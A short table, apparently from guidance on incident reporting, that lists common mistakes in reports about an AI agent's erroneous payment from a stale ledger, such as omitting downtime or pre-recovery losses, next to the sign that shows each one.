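| Blaming only the software fault | The cause is "stale ledger", with no explanation of why the agent paid from it |
| Subtracting recoveries too early | The report gives a loss of €240,000 and no figure before recovery |
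| Ignoring a halt that staff chose | The operations log shows a three-hour halt, but the report gives no downtime |
| Waiting for the root cause | The first notification is late and already contains a finished analysis |
| Treating missing evidence as a "no" | The record rules out a fault in the model, but nobody obtained the vendor's logs |
| Keeping first-day figures | The loss has no date, and the entry still describes recovered money as missing |
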